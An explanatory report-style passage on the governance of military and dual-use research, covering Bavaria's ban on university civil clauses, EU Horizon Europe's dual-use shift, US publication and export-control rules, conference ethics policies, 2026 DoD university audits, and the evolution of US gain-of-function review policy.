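Bavaria banned civil clauses in a law of 23 July 2024 to support the German armed forces. The *Gesetz zur Förderung der Bundeswehr in Bayern* (2024), published in the Bayerisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt, also allows research results to be used for the military purposes of Germany and its NATO allies. *Militarisierung im Bildungssektor Bayern* (2024), by the Bundesvereinigung Opfer der NS-Militärjustiz, quotes passages that forbid universities to restrict their research to civil uses. In the debate recorded by the Bayerischer Landtag,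 the state parliament, Wolfgang Fackler of the governing Christian Social Union argued that there is no freedom without security and called the law a model for others. No Bavarian university had a civil clause at the time.

About 200 plaintiffs, led by the education union GEW, challenged the law in Bavaria's constitutional court, which ruled on 3 March 2026. The result is easy to misreport. According to the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), the court reached different conclusions on three provisions about universities:

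- It struck down a duty to work with the armed forces whenever the state's science ministry declared this necessary for national security. Only the federal government can make laws on defence, so the provision also violated academic freedom.
- It upheld a general instruction to universities to cooperate with the armed forces.
- It refused to consider the challenge to the ban on civil clauses, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the ban could violate their rights.

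The ban therefore remains in force, but the court did not fully test it. The judges read it as protecting individual researchers, since a university can no longer stop an inventor from offering results to the armed forces. They added that it does not let the armed forces simply take researchers' results. A university might still argue that the ban interferes with its right to govern itself. Only a holder of that right can bring such a claim (Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof, *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026*, 2026), and no university or faculty was among the plaintiffs.

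The union GEW called the constitutional court's ruling a significant partial success (*Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr Kooperation an Hochschulen*, 2026), which is fair as far as compulsory cooperation with the Bundeswehr goes.

The court's reasoning, like Ruina's objection to the SDI campaign, puts the individual researcher's choice first. Goessner argues instead that academic freedom allows a university to restrict itself voluntarily. The two sides disagree about whose freedom matters more when a majority of colleagues wants a rule and a minority doesn't. Under Bavaria's ban on civil clauses, individual professors can still refuse military work.

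### The European Union's civil-only rule

The law that set up Horizon Europe, the European Union's current research programme, requires funded projects to have an "exclusive focus on civil applications". Researchers can still develop technology with military uses, as long as the project itself has a civil aim. A lab that broke the terms of its grant could lose the money, which is a stronger sanction than any university's civil clause provides.

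The EU has made an exception to the civil-only rule in Horizon Europe, its research funding programme. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653*, adopted in December 2025, changed the rules for parts of the programme's European Innovation Council, which mainly supports companies with risky new products. The Council's start-up scheme can now back technology with both civil and military uses, and its scheme for growing companies can invest in critical defence technology. Lawmakers cited the war in Ukraine and the trouble that small defence firms have in raising money.

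The first defence call followed in June 2026. It offers €100 million in total and up to €30 million per company, according to EUbusiness's *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026), which describes it as the first direct EU investment in the shares of defence companies. A university spin-off could benefit, but a professor's ordinary Horizon Europe project must still be civil.

The larger change would come in the programme for 2028–34. The Council of the European Union's *EU research and innovation for dual use, security and defence* (2025) sets out the case for it, drawing on an expert group chaired by Manuel Heitor, a former Portuguese science minister. The group argued that almost any new technology has military uses, and that a modern army needs almost every kind of research, including nutrition. It advised the EU to accept dual use, meaning both civil and military use, as inevitable.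 This is a good argument against excluding dual-use technologies, but the current rule restricts only a project's purpose, which researchers can usually identify.

In June 2026, national governments in the Council of the EU agreed on most of their position on Horizon Europe. They want "dual-use by design" to be a general principle of the programme (Council of the European Union, *Horizon Europe Package*, 2026). They would also let the European Innovation Council fund defence-focused work, up to a fixed share of part of the budget.

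The European University Association, which represents more than 900 members, objected to allowing dual-use projects throughout the programme, warning that this could weaken the programme's civil character (EUA, 2026). It also opposed funding projects that are only for defence. It accepted that there could be special calls for dual-use projects, provided they were clearly marked and had strong safeguards. Such calls would at least let researchers know what they were applying for.

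The matter was still open in early December 2026. The European Parliament's research committee had adopted its position on 10 November by 67 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. It backed a budget of €200 billion instead of the Commission's €175 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). The full Parliament had yet to approve the position, and talks with governments could start only once they had agreed on overall funding. A study for the Parliament urged the EU to prioritise dual-use technologies in its next long-term budget, as the European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026) reported on 25 November.

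### Which commitments changed what people did

The record suggests that a commitment might be more likely to last if it makes a narrow promise, names a target and carries consequences for breaking it. The table compares the cases on the last two features.

| Commitment | Named target | Cost of breaking it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDI pledge, 1985–86 | One funding programme | Colleagues' disapproval | Signatories mostly refused, and others took the money |
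| Autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | None | Criticism, some resignations | DeepMind's owner gave DoD broad access to its models |
| Robot makers' promise, 2022 | The makers' own products | Loss of customers' trust | Makers seem to have complied, but others armed similar robots |
| KAIST's promise, 2018 | One research centre | Loss of foreign partners | No known breach and no outside check |
| Science Council statement, 2017 | One grant scheme | None from the Council | Few applications for years, then a sharp rise |
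| German civil clauses | None | Usually none | Bavaria banned them, and some universities dropped theirs |
| EU civil-only rule | One research programme | Loss of the grant | Lawmakers made an exception and may go further |

Pledges, boycotts and civil clauses seem to hold better when they name a specific target. SDI signatories, KAIST and Japanese universities all knew exactly which money or centre was in question, and so did their critics. Under the 2018 pledge and the German civil clauses, people can still argue about whether a project counts.

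A pledge can probably work without narrow wording. Japan's Science Council rejected all research for military purposes, and its stance coincided with the largest measurable change in academics' behaviour. The principle probably worked because it was applied to a specific grant scheme and because universities set up their own reviews. A narrow promise is easier to check, but it may cover so little that keeping it is easy, as with KAIST.

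KAIST responded quickly to the threat of a boycott, and the risk of losing a grant gives researchers a good reason to follow the EU's rule. But whoever imposes a penalty can also withdraw or change it. Walsh's group ended its boycott without checking the centre's work, and the EU's lawmakers rewrote their rule. Penalties can also be used against those who restrict military use, as Anthropic's dispute with DoD showed.

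These few well-known cases differ in many ways, so they can't show which feature matters most. Politics may explain more than the design of the commitments does. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Japanese academics applied for more defence money, some German universities reconsidered their civil clauses, Bavaria banned new ones and the EU loosened its rule. These commitments all weakened within a few years of one another, despite having very different wording and penalties.

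Effects on norms, meaning what researchers think their colleagues should do, are harder to measure than effects on behaviour. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, AI researchers objected far more to lethal autonomous weapons than to other military uses. This matches the aims of the 2015 and 2018 campaigns, but researchers may have signed because they already held that opinion. A survey from before 2015 would help show whether the campaigns changed opinion, but none seems to exist.

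Norms are also visible in what institutions feel they have to explain. KAIST's president replied almost immediately to a letter from 50 foreigners, which the university could have ignored, and adopted their standard. Google had to delete a published promise, and its staff used that promise against it. Neither case proves that the norm is strong, since Google went ahead. But a company or university that has made no promise can change its policy without anyone noticing.

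A norm in favour of military research can spread in the same way. No Bavarian university had a civil clause when the state banned them, so the ban's immediate effect was mainly to show universities what the state expected. "Dual-use by design" could have a similar effect across Europe, even if most grants still go to civil projects.

A department that wants its promise to last could name the sponsors or kinds of project it refuses, and publish a yearly list of the defence grants it has accepted and turned down. Colleagues could then spot a breach without seeing confidential proposals. They could also tell whether the department had refused offers that would break its promise or had received none.

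## Who controls what is published

Any army can read the research a department publishes, even if the department refuses every defence grant. In the United States, departments that accept defence money can usually publish their work too, because a Cold War directive limits how far the government may restrict university research.

### Classified or free to publish

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel, chaired by the former Cornell president Dale Corson, concluded in 1982 that a lot of technology had leaked but that open university research had contributed little. Reagan cited this finding in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*.

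Under NSDD-189, the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency must classify the research, and it must consider doing so before making the award. A programme manager who thinks a robot-swarm project is too sensitive to publish is therefore supposed to classify it, which requires cleared staff and secure rooms, or let the professor publish, rather than ask the professor to keep unclassified results quiet.

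Reagan's definition of fundamental research depends on whether researchers ordinarily publish and share the results, not on how far the work is from a weapon. It therefore includes applied work and can cover a professor's research on a drone meant for soldiers.

Universities had wanted such a rule. *US Reverses Policy on Research Rules* (1985), a news report from Harvard, reported that agencies had proposed publication limits even for contracts unrelated to defence, and that Harvard and many other universities rejected all classified and restricted research, citing academic freedom. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a Physics Today editorial, welcomed the directive as a policy scientists had "fought hard" for.

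The directive forbids other restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned soon afterwards that this exception left the administration a loophole. Congress has passed several such statutes, including the export-control laws.

DoD has reaffirmed the policy at least twice. After the September 2001 attacks, researchers complained that agencies were restricting unclassified work, and in June 2008 the under secretary John Young told DoD's agencies to stop, according to *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In 2010 his successor, Ashton Carter, repeated that classification was "the only appropriate mechanism" for control. FAS couldn't see what had prompted Carter's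 memo, but the memo may mean that some officials were still adding restrictions.

### How a lab loses the exemption

US export controls cover information as well as equipment. The State Department regulates military technology, and the Commerce Department regulates technology with both civil and military uses. Both treat telling a foreign citizen about controlled technology as an export, even if the conversation takes place in the United States. A professor who explains a controlled guidance method to a Chinese doctoral student may need a licence.

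Both departments exempt the results of fundamental research, which they define in much the same words as Reagan did in NSDD-189. COGR (2001), an association of research universities, traced the exemption to that directive in a handout for its members. The exemption itself is in the departments' own regulations, and the directive supplies the policy behind it.

A university can lose the exemption for fundamental research by agreeing to restrict publication. For example, if a navigation lab accepts more money from the Army in return for letting Army officials approve each paper, its results may no longer count as fundamental research, even though the algorithm is the same. The university then has to check whether the technology is on a control list. If it is, the professor may not be able to present it at a conference abroad, and foreign students can't work on it until the university gets licences.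 Many doctoral students in American robotics labs come from other countries, so a lab can lose much of its staff.

A sponsor can usually still ask for a short delay to file a patent or to remove its own confidential information. Losing the exemption matters little if the technology isn't on a control list, and many general algorithms aren't. Even a lab that publishes everything may need a licence to let a foreign student use a controlled thermal camera, because the exemption doesn't cover equipment.

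In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, of breaking arms-export law. He had let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work on an Air Force project to steer drones with plasma devices. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

### Carnegie Mellon's policy

Many universities protect the exemption by refusing publication restrictions in their academic departments. Carnegie Mellon University's *Policy on Restricted Research* (1988) defines "restricted" research as classified research and any other work whose sponsor requires a publication delay of more than six months. The university bars such work from its departments but allows it in "semi-autonomous" units. The policy names two of these, the Software Engineering Institute and the Mellon Institute.

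A professor who wants to do restricted research has to take internal leave or work for one of these units as a consultant. The research can't count towards promotion until the professor is free to publish it. Students can't use it for academic credit, must receive a written warning of this before they start, and can't be required to do it as a condition of admission or financial aid. The rules are stricter for work that students need for their degrees: a sponsor can ask only for a 30-day delay in publication to remove its own confidential information.

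The university also requires its research council to review a yearly list of restricted contracts, which gives the title, sponsor, lead researcher and amount of each. The council reports to the faculty and student senates on the nature and overall impact of the work.

Carnegie Mellon's six-month limit on publication delays doesn't match the export rules exactly. A 60-day sponsor review for sensitive military details would be within the limit but could still endanger the exemption from those rules. Professors seem to be stricter in practice. According to the university's *Publication Policy*, they normally won't accept more than 30 days.

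Other universities are more flexible. Under its policy *Classified or Sensitive Research*, the University of Louisville typically declines restrictions on publication, but may accept them if, for example, they affect only a small part of the results and don't harm anyone's chances of promotion.

Neither policy is designed to screen research by its purpose. A Carnegie Mellon department could work on autonomy for a combat vehicle if the sponsor let it publish, but it would have to turn down a medical project whose sponsor wanted to keep the results secret for a year.

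### Openness helps every army

Some professors in the United States defend their grants by pointing out that the research is open. The law gives them another reason to publish, because publishing lets their foreign students keep working on the research. But an army that did not fund the research can also get the method from the publication, as Scaramuzza's experience with the Lanius drone suggests.

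A researcher troubled by the military uses of their work can choose to withhold a result, since NSDD-189 limits the government and not researchers. But a lab that delivers its code to DoD and keeps it from the public can no longer claim that its work is open to all. Withholding the code from everyone may break the lab's contract, because sponsors often require software as a deliverable.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

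Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to judge whether publishing a result would make misuse more or less likely. They wrote after OpenAI had delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse. Both sides in the debate over that decision had borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers often publish software flaws so that others can fix them.

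Shevlane and Dafoe first ask how much a publication adds to what attackers can do. An attacker who would have discovered the method anyway gains little, and so does one who lacks the skill or money to apply it. Attackers in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", gain the most. Who is in that zone depends on what the researcher releases. A paper with a new idea mainly helps capable groups, while working code and trained models help weaker ones.

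They then ask what defenders can do with the same information. This depends on whether defenders already knew of the danger, how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists, and how hard it is to put in place everywhere. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders, because a company can write a fix in weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Publishing work that could aid drone attacks helps them less. A drone could hit an oil facility at many points and from many directions, so the owners have no cheap fix to install.

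Under this framework, the effect of publishing a method for fast indoor flight depends on who reads it. The largest armies could probably develop the method themselves. A small armed group could do more with code that runs on a commercial quadcopter than with the equations. A mid-sized arms company would gain from both the equations and the code. Defenders would learn something about the drone's weaknesses, such as darkness or smoke, but they couldn't protect a building with a software update. This is a reason to publish the method and withhold the ready-to-use code, although doing so makes the results harder for other researchers to check.

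Many researchers would justify publishing by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think that researchers should ignore this and ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. That is sensible if the field can agree on a rule, but without one, a lab that holds back its code may lose credit for the work and prevent very little.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing computer security research. Their main reason is that misuse of AI often exploits human habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are harder to change than software. This reason applies better to fraud than to drones, so the physical example is more useful for autonomy research.

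The framework also leaves out much of what matters in war, because it covers direct, intentional misuse but not wider effects such as military instability. It excludes the general benefits of open science and requires someone to decide who the attackers and defenders are. When both sides in a war use the same drones to attack and defend, a published navigation method helps both, and whether that is bad depends on one's view of the war.

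### The case against restricting research

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, worry more about restrictions on research than about its publication. They expect governments that see AI as a vital military technology to review and censor papers, limit researchers' travel and refuse visas, much as governments did with nuclear scientists. They also want strict limits on autonomous weapons, which they think will make wars easier to start because fewer of the attacker's soldiers will die.

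They argue that such measures wouldn't stop the weapons, because the methods and the people who understand them have already spread around the world. They also argue that blocking exports of the most advanced chips wouldn't help much. Their example is the V-BAT, an American military drone whose swarming software runs on a small computer that performs about 100 trillion operations a second. The US export limit they cite was 48 times higher.

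Restrictions can also backfire. The United States expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen early in the Cold War, and he went on to lead China's rocket programme.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues' argument is strong for results that are already public but weaker for new ones, because a delay of two or three years could matter in a war even if the method eventually spreads. They also argue that the quality of military data, such as images of real vehicles under camouflage, will limit these weapons more than algorithms will. They would therefore protect military datasets and trained weapon models, and leave basic AI research unrestricted. Few academic labs need such data, so this would affect universities little.

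Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that restricting papers also makes it harder for outsiders to see what labs are doing. Much of the criticism of the Penn drones and of computer-vision research relied on published papers. If the labs had published nothing, the same armies might have had the technology while critics knew less about it.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want universities to treat defence money the way many treat money from companies, with ethics training, administrative oversight and clear rules about which projects are acceptable. They don't ask universities to give it up.

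### What conferences and journals do

AI conferences have some power over publication, but they use it mainly for problems other than military use. NeurIPS has the clearest rule on weapons. Under the code of ethics it adopted in 2023, it doesn't accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. It also tells authors to consider foreseeable ways people could use their work to injure or kill.

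Reviewers can flag a paper for a separate ethics review. Volunteers with relevant expertise then advise the programme chairs, the researchers who run that year's conference, and the chairs decide. In 2020, the first year of ethics review, the chairs rejected four of about 9,500 submissions on ethical grounds. That figure, which predates the rule on weapons, covers every kind of ethical problem, so it doesn't show how often military use was the reason.

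The words "primary goal" make the rule narrow. The Penn team's goal was to fly a drone fast without GPS, so its papers would pass even though DARPA wanted the drone for soldiers. A paper on choosing the best moment to detonate a warhead would fail, but it would probably have gone to a defence journal anyway.

ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, asks authors for an impact statement similar to the broader-impact statements that NeurIPS once required. For papers without unusual risks, it supplies a one-sentence statement that no consequence needs highlighting. Simmons-Edler and colleagues conceded in their impact statement that if an aggressive power built fully autonomous weapons that nobody could otherwise counter, other countries might need such weapons as a deterrent.

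The two largest robotics conferences, ICRA and IROS, publish under the rules of IEEE, the international engineering society. IEEE requires authors to report ethics approval for research on people or animals. Its code of ethics requires engineers to put public safety first but doesn't mention weapons. One IEEE journal regularly publishes papers on missile guidance. A robotics reviewer who objects to a paper's military use therefore has little to appeal to beyond the general duty to protect public safety.

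Rejecting a paper does little to keep its method secret, since many researchers post their papers online before or during review. Journals have occasionally held back dangerous results, as when two of them delayed papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus, but AI and robotics have no comparable case involving a weapon.

Governments can put pressure on publishers too. In May 2019, after the US government restricted trade with the Chinese company Huawei, IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers. It lifted the ban within days, once the Commerce Department had clarified the rules. Huawei's engineers could still submit papers during the ban.

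### Vetting and audits in 2026

The US government has recently focused more on researchers' foreign ties than on their papers. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to recommend ways for universities to monitor foreign students and staff and report their activities under immigration law, according to *Securitizing the University* (Jamshidi, 2025).

The US Department of Defense (DoD) had only two people overseeing the vetting of 27,000 research awards for ties to adversaries, according to an inspector general's report finished in May 2025 and later declassified. In *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, Sternstein (2026) reported in April that DoD would use software to screen the academics it funds, including AI researchers.

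Under DoD's rules, a researcher can't lose a grant just for writing a paper with a scientist in China. Officials must review the outside funding and affiliations each researcher has disclosed. Sternstein reported fears that software would mistake old or harmless partnerships for current ones. Some academics recalled the first Trump administration's China Initiative, in which prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that vets people for security clearances, said such software was useful for finding patterns but human analysts should assess context and intent.

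On 17 August 2026 the DoD went further and ordered 30 universities to review their ties with institutions on an official list and with organisations linked to rebranded Confucius Institutes (Chinese-funded language and culture centres). The department said the universities had to end problematic partnerships to stay eligible for future federal research funding, and report back by 31 August. Losing this funding could close entire research groups or departments, according to Physics World.

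The list names 130 institutions, mostly in China, with several in Russia and Iran. Section 1286 of the 2019 defence authorisation act required DoD to keep it. Hollingsworth (2026), in *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance’ audit on foreign university partnerships*, reported that Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins were among the 30 universities. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that DoD had implied wrongdoing without evidence. She said most of the council's members had moved away from the listed institutions after the first list appeared, and worried that DoD would hold universities responsible for older partnerships.

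In October DoD announced that all 30 audited universities had dealt with their ties to listed institutions. The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026) said universities had ended or would end 80 relationships. The department itself reported more than 80 "termination-related actions", some of them precautionary and involving institutions that weren't on the list, according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026).

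That is fewer than three actions per university on average. It fits Spreitzer's account that most ties had already ended, although the universities had only two weeks to look for any that remained. The precautionary cases suggest that some universities went beyond what DoD asked, and DoD publicly praised seven of them, including Penn State and Virginia Tech. Universities that depend on DoD have good reason to cut a doubtful tie, so the effects may extend well beyond the list. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026) called the "steady erosion" of research links harmful to both countries.

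The audits seem to conflict with NSDD-189, since ending a partnership restricts how researchers conduct unclassified work. But the list comes from an act of Congress, so DoD can invoke NSDD-189's exception for statutes, which was a concern in the *Bulletin* article in the 1980s.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues were partly right about what governments would do. Officials have put pressure on foreign collaboration, but the 2026 measures left American professors free to publish unclassified fundamental research. The measures also do not limit military uses. A robotics lab can still develop targeting software with an approved partner. Engineers at a listed Chinese university can still download that lab's published papers, but an agricultural project with the same university could cost an American institution DoD money.

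## How dual-use review works in the life sciences

A robotics lab in the United States can usually start and publish an unclassified project without a formal review of how others might misuse it. Since 2012 the government has required such a review for some research on dangerous germs, which officials call dual use research of concern (DURC). *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* quotes the official definition, which covers life-science research whose results "could be misapplied to do harm with no, or only minor, modification". "Dual use" here refers to beneficial and harmful uses, not civil and military ones.

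Reviewers try to prevent misuse and accidents in research that scientists do for good reasons. A terrorist might copy a published method, or a germ might escape from the laboratory studying it. Reviewers don't have to decide whether an army should have the results, because the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already bans states from developing biological weapons.

### The Fink report's seven experiments

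In 2001 researchers in Canberra reported that they had accidentally made mousepox, a relative of smallpox, much more deadly. They were trying to make mice infertile to control mouse plagues, but the altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice. The result raised the question of whether the same change would help smallpox get past a vaccine.

Partly because of such cases, a committee under the MIT geneticist Gerald Fink wrote the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). The Fink report named seven kinds of experiment that someone should review before they begin, because they might:

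- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a germ resistant to useful drugs;
- make a germ more lethal, or a harmless one dangerous;
- help a germ spread more easily;
- change which species it can infect;
- help it escape diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn a germ or toxin into a weapon.

The committee wanted approval to come from the biosafety committees that already oversaw genetic engineering at some 400 American institutions. It also proposed a national advisory board and left publication decisions to scientists and journals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*. The government soon set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could advise against an experiment or a paper but could not forbid either. The government did not make local review compulsory for another decade.

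### The bird-flu papers

In late 2011 the board had to advise on two papers about H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Nearly all of the roughly 600 people known to have had H5N1 had caught it from birds, and more than half had died. The researchers wanted to learn whether the virus could evolve to spread between people, and which mutations health officials should watch for.

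In December the board advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Under NSDD-189, the US government could only ask the journals to withhold those details. The work led flu researchers to halt such experiments for a year, as The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* recounts.

Redaction was hard to carry out because health officials in countries with infected poultry had a good claim to see the mutations, and nobody had a system for sending the details only to them. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. The board then read revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by June. The Dutch government had also made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his final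 version to *Science*.

By the time the board saw the papers, the experiments were finished and editors, referees and colleagues had read the drafts. A review at that stage may keep a method from some readers, but it is too late to prevent an accident during the experiments.

### Lists of agents and experiments

The government therefore moved the review to an earlier stage. In March 2012, while the board was reconsidering the papers, the Obama administration told agencies to look for risky projects among those they funded. Critics feared that the flu studies could give terrorists "a road map for making a bioweapon", according to *Policy On High-Risk Biological Research Tightened*, a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. In September 2014 the administration gave universities review duties too.

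Both policies applied only if a project involved one of 15 listed agents, such as Ebola virus or the plague bacterium, and might produce one of seven listed effects, which largely followed the Fink report's list of experiments. Suppose a lab wanted to make plague bacteria resistant to an antibiotic to learn how resistance arises. Under the 2014 policy, the lead scientist had to refer the project to the university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people, which decided whether it was DURC. If it was, the university had 30 days to notify the funding agency and 90 days to send it a draft risk plan. The plan might limit who could handle the bacteria, add safety measures or set out how the lab would publish its results. The experiment could then usually go ahead.

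The same experiment on tuberculosis needed no such review, because the tuberculosis bacterium was not on the list. The viruses that cause SARS and MERS were not on it either, according to the Associated Press' *US issues new rules for university germ research* (2014), which quoted a university official who expected the government to add more agents. The list was easy to apply, but it left out any danger its compilers had not foreseen. It did include H5N1, and both policies would have covered the ferret experiments, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

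In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped paying for certain "gain-of-function" experiments on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Biologists use "gain of function" for many routine techniques that give an organism a new property, but in policy debates it usually means making a germ more dangerous. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for proposals likely to enhance a germ that could cause a pandemic. A panel of officials would weigh the risks and benefits before the department paid for the work. Klotz and Koblentz, who advise an arms-control group, thought the principles were reasonable but the review could be stronger. One weakness was that staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, chose which proposals to send to the panel. It apparently saw only three in its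 first five years.

The Biden administration merged these rules in May 2024 and lengthened the list of agents. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, gave the new policy an A minus in an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but objected that the public would learn little about the projects under review. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who often warns against obstructing virus research, was also fairly positive. It was unusual for the two to agree. The policy never took effect. On 5 May 2025, a day before universities had to comply, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy, though they took more than 14 months.

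### The July 2026 policy

The United States Government (2026) published the replacement, *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July. It drops the list of agents, so the rules now cover almost any microorganism that can harm people, animals, plants, food or the environment. It keeps the seven effects nearly unchanged, but experiments that produce them can now lose all federal support. The 2014 policy required only a committee and a risk plan.

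The government will not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these effects:

- making an agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules;
- weakening immunity or a vaccine;
- helping an agent resist drugs or avoid detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
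- making a population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The ban applies only if the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences", such as an epidemic, large trade losses or the release of dangerous information. Research that merely "could potentially" have such results can be funded after an outside review. The two will often be hard to tell apart. For example, companies developing an antiviral drug routinely grow the virus alongside it to see how resistance develops, which literally produces one of the seven effects. A reviewer could treat that as prohibited, reviewable or harmless, depending on the virus and how likely serious harm seems. A footnote allows reviewers to weigh the benefits to new medicines against the harm.

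The policy bars funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", which include China. The ban does not cover purely computational work, including AI models of germs, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. A White House group will monitor this computational work.

A proposal for laboratory work goes through these steps:

1. Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist decides whether the project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research and attests to the answer in writing. A university official certifies the application.
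2. If it might, the scientist and the institutional review entity carry out a first analysis of risks and benefits. The entity still needs at least five expert members, who must have no conflict of interest, and the government encourages universities to include local residents.
3. If an agency wants to fund the project, the scientist and the entity write a full assessment and a plan to ensure that the work never becomes prohibited research. The plan can't be a way of doing prohibited research more safely.
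4. An independent third-party review body, which serves all agencies, makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. Emergency or national-security projects can get an answer in 30 days.
5. The university's entity checks a funded project at least once a year. If the work may have become prohibited research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.

The review body is independent of any single funding agency but not of the government, since the agencies create it and officials sit on it alongside outside specialists. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has said that agencies will no longer be able to assess their own work, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* report. The body must publish its members' names and an annual report. Each year it may also audit up to 25% of the attestations in which scientists said their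 projects raised no concern.

An agency can immediately withdraw funding from a scientist or university that breaks the rules and bar them from federal life-science money for up to five years. Universities must also accept that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The word comes from the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue for three times its losses. A wrong answer on a form could therefore cost a university far more than the grant, which gives its lawyers good reason to be cautious about borderline projects, including harmless ones.

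Much of this still depends on guidance from the agencies, which the policy required within 120 days, or by 17 November 2026. None appears to have come out by early December. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still included the policy among future changes. Agencies may say they have until mid-January 2027, because another passage of the policy gives them 180 days. Universities have the same 180 days to set up their review entities, so they could have to do this before they know what the agencies expect.

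### What review has stopped, and at what cost

The clearest evidence of projects being stopped comes from 2025, when NIH suspended awards outside the ordinary review procedure. NIH's *Implementation Update*, published that June, set out how the agency would end or suspend research under the executive order. The activist organisation Treatment Action Group counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, and reported that an NIH letter had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Experts do not usually consider tuberculosis a likely cause of a sudden pandemic, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. The *Science* report adds that some of the suspended projects studied antibodies and did not work directly with a germ.

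Staff at NIH's infectious-disease institute identified projects that might fall under the order, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. NIH's leadership called this inappropriate and had them submit the full list for suspension, according to an NIH post reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. In July 2026, NIH said the projects would stay paused until it had set its own requirements (*USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). Many have therefore been on hold for well over a year without a completed review, which makes the suspensions harder to defend as a temporary precaution. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) told NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were making the country more vulnerable to infectious disease.

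There seems to be no full count of the projects that reviewers examined, changed or stopped before 2025. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, published in 2014, described the available figures as fragmentary and said this made it hard to learn from experience. Low numbers are also hard to interpret, since they could mean that dangerous experiments are rare, that scientists avoid them because of the rules, or that nobody recognises them.

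Few journals reported reviewing dual-use papers. Researchers at a US environmental-health institute surveyed 400 life-science journals, and 155 replied. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, 12 of the 155 (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use papers, and nine (5.8%) had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. The number that had reviewed one was probably higher, because one editor had handled such papers without ever having heard the term "dual use".

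Universities and laboratories reported more. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* describes a survey of American institutions in which 89 of 209 respondents at public institutions said that their workplace did research they considered subject to the 2014 policy. So did 25 of 92 at private non-profit institutions and nine of 49 at private companies. The overall share was 35%, which is surprisingly large for a policy that covered only 15 agents. Some respondents may have counted projects that needed checking but turned out not to be DURC, and several may have worked at the same institution. Institutions with larger biosafety teams were more likely to report such research, either because they do riskier work and hire more staff for it or because larger teams notice more. The survey results don't show which explanation is right.

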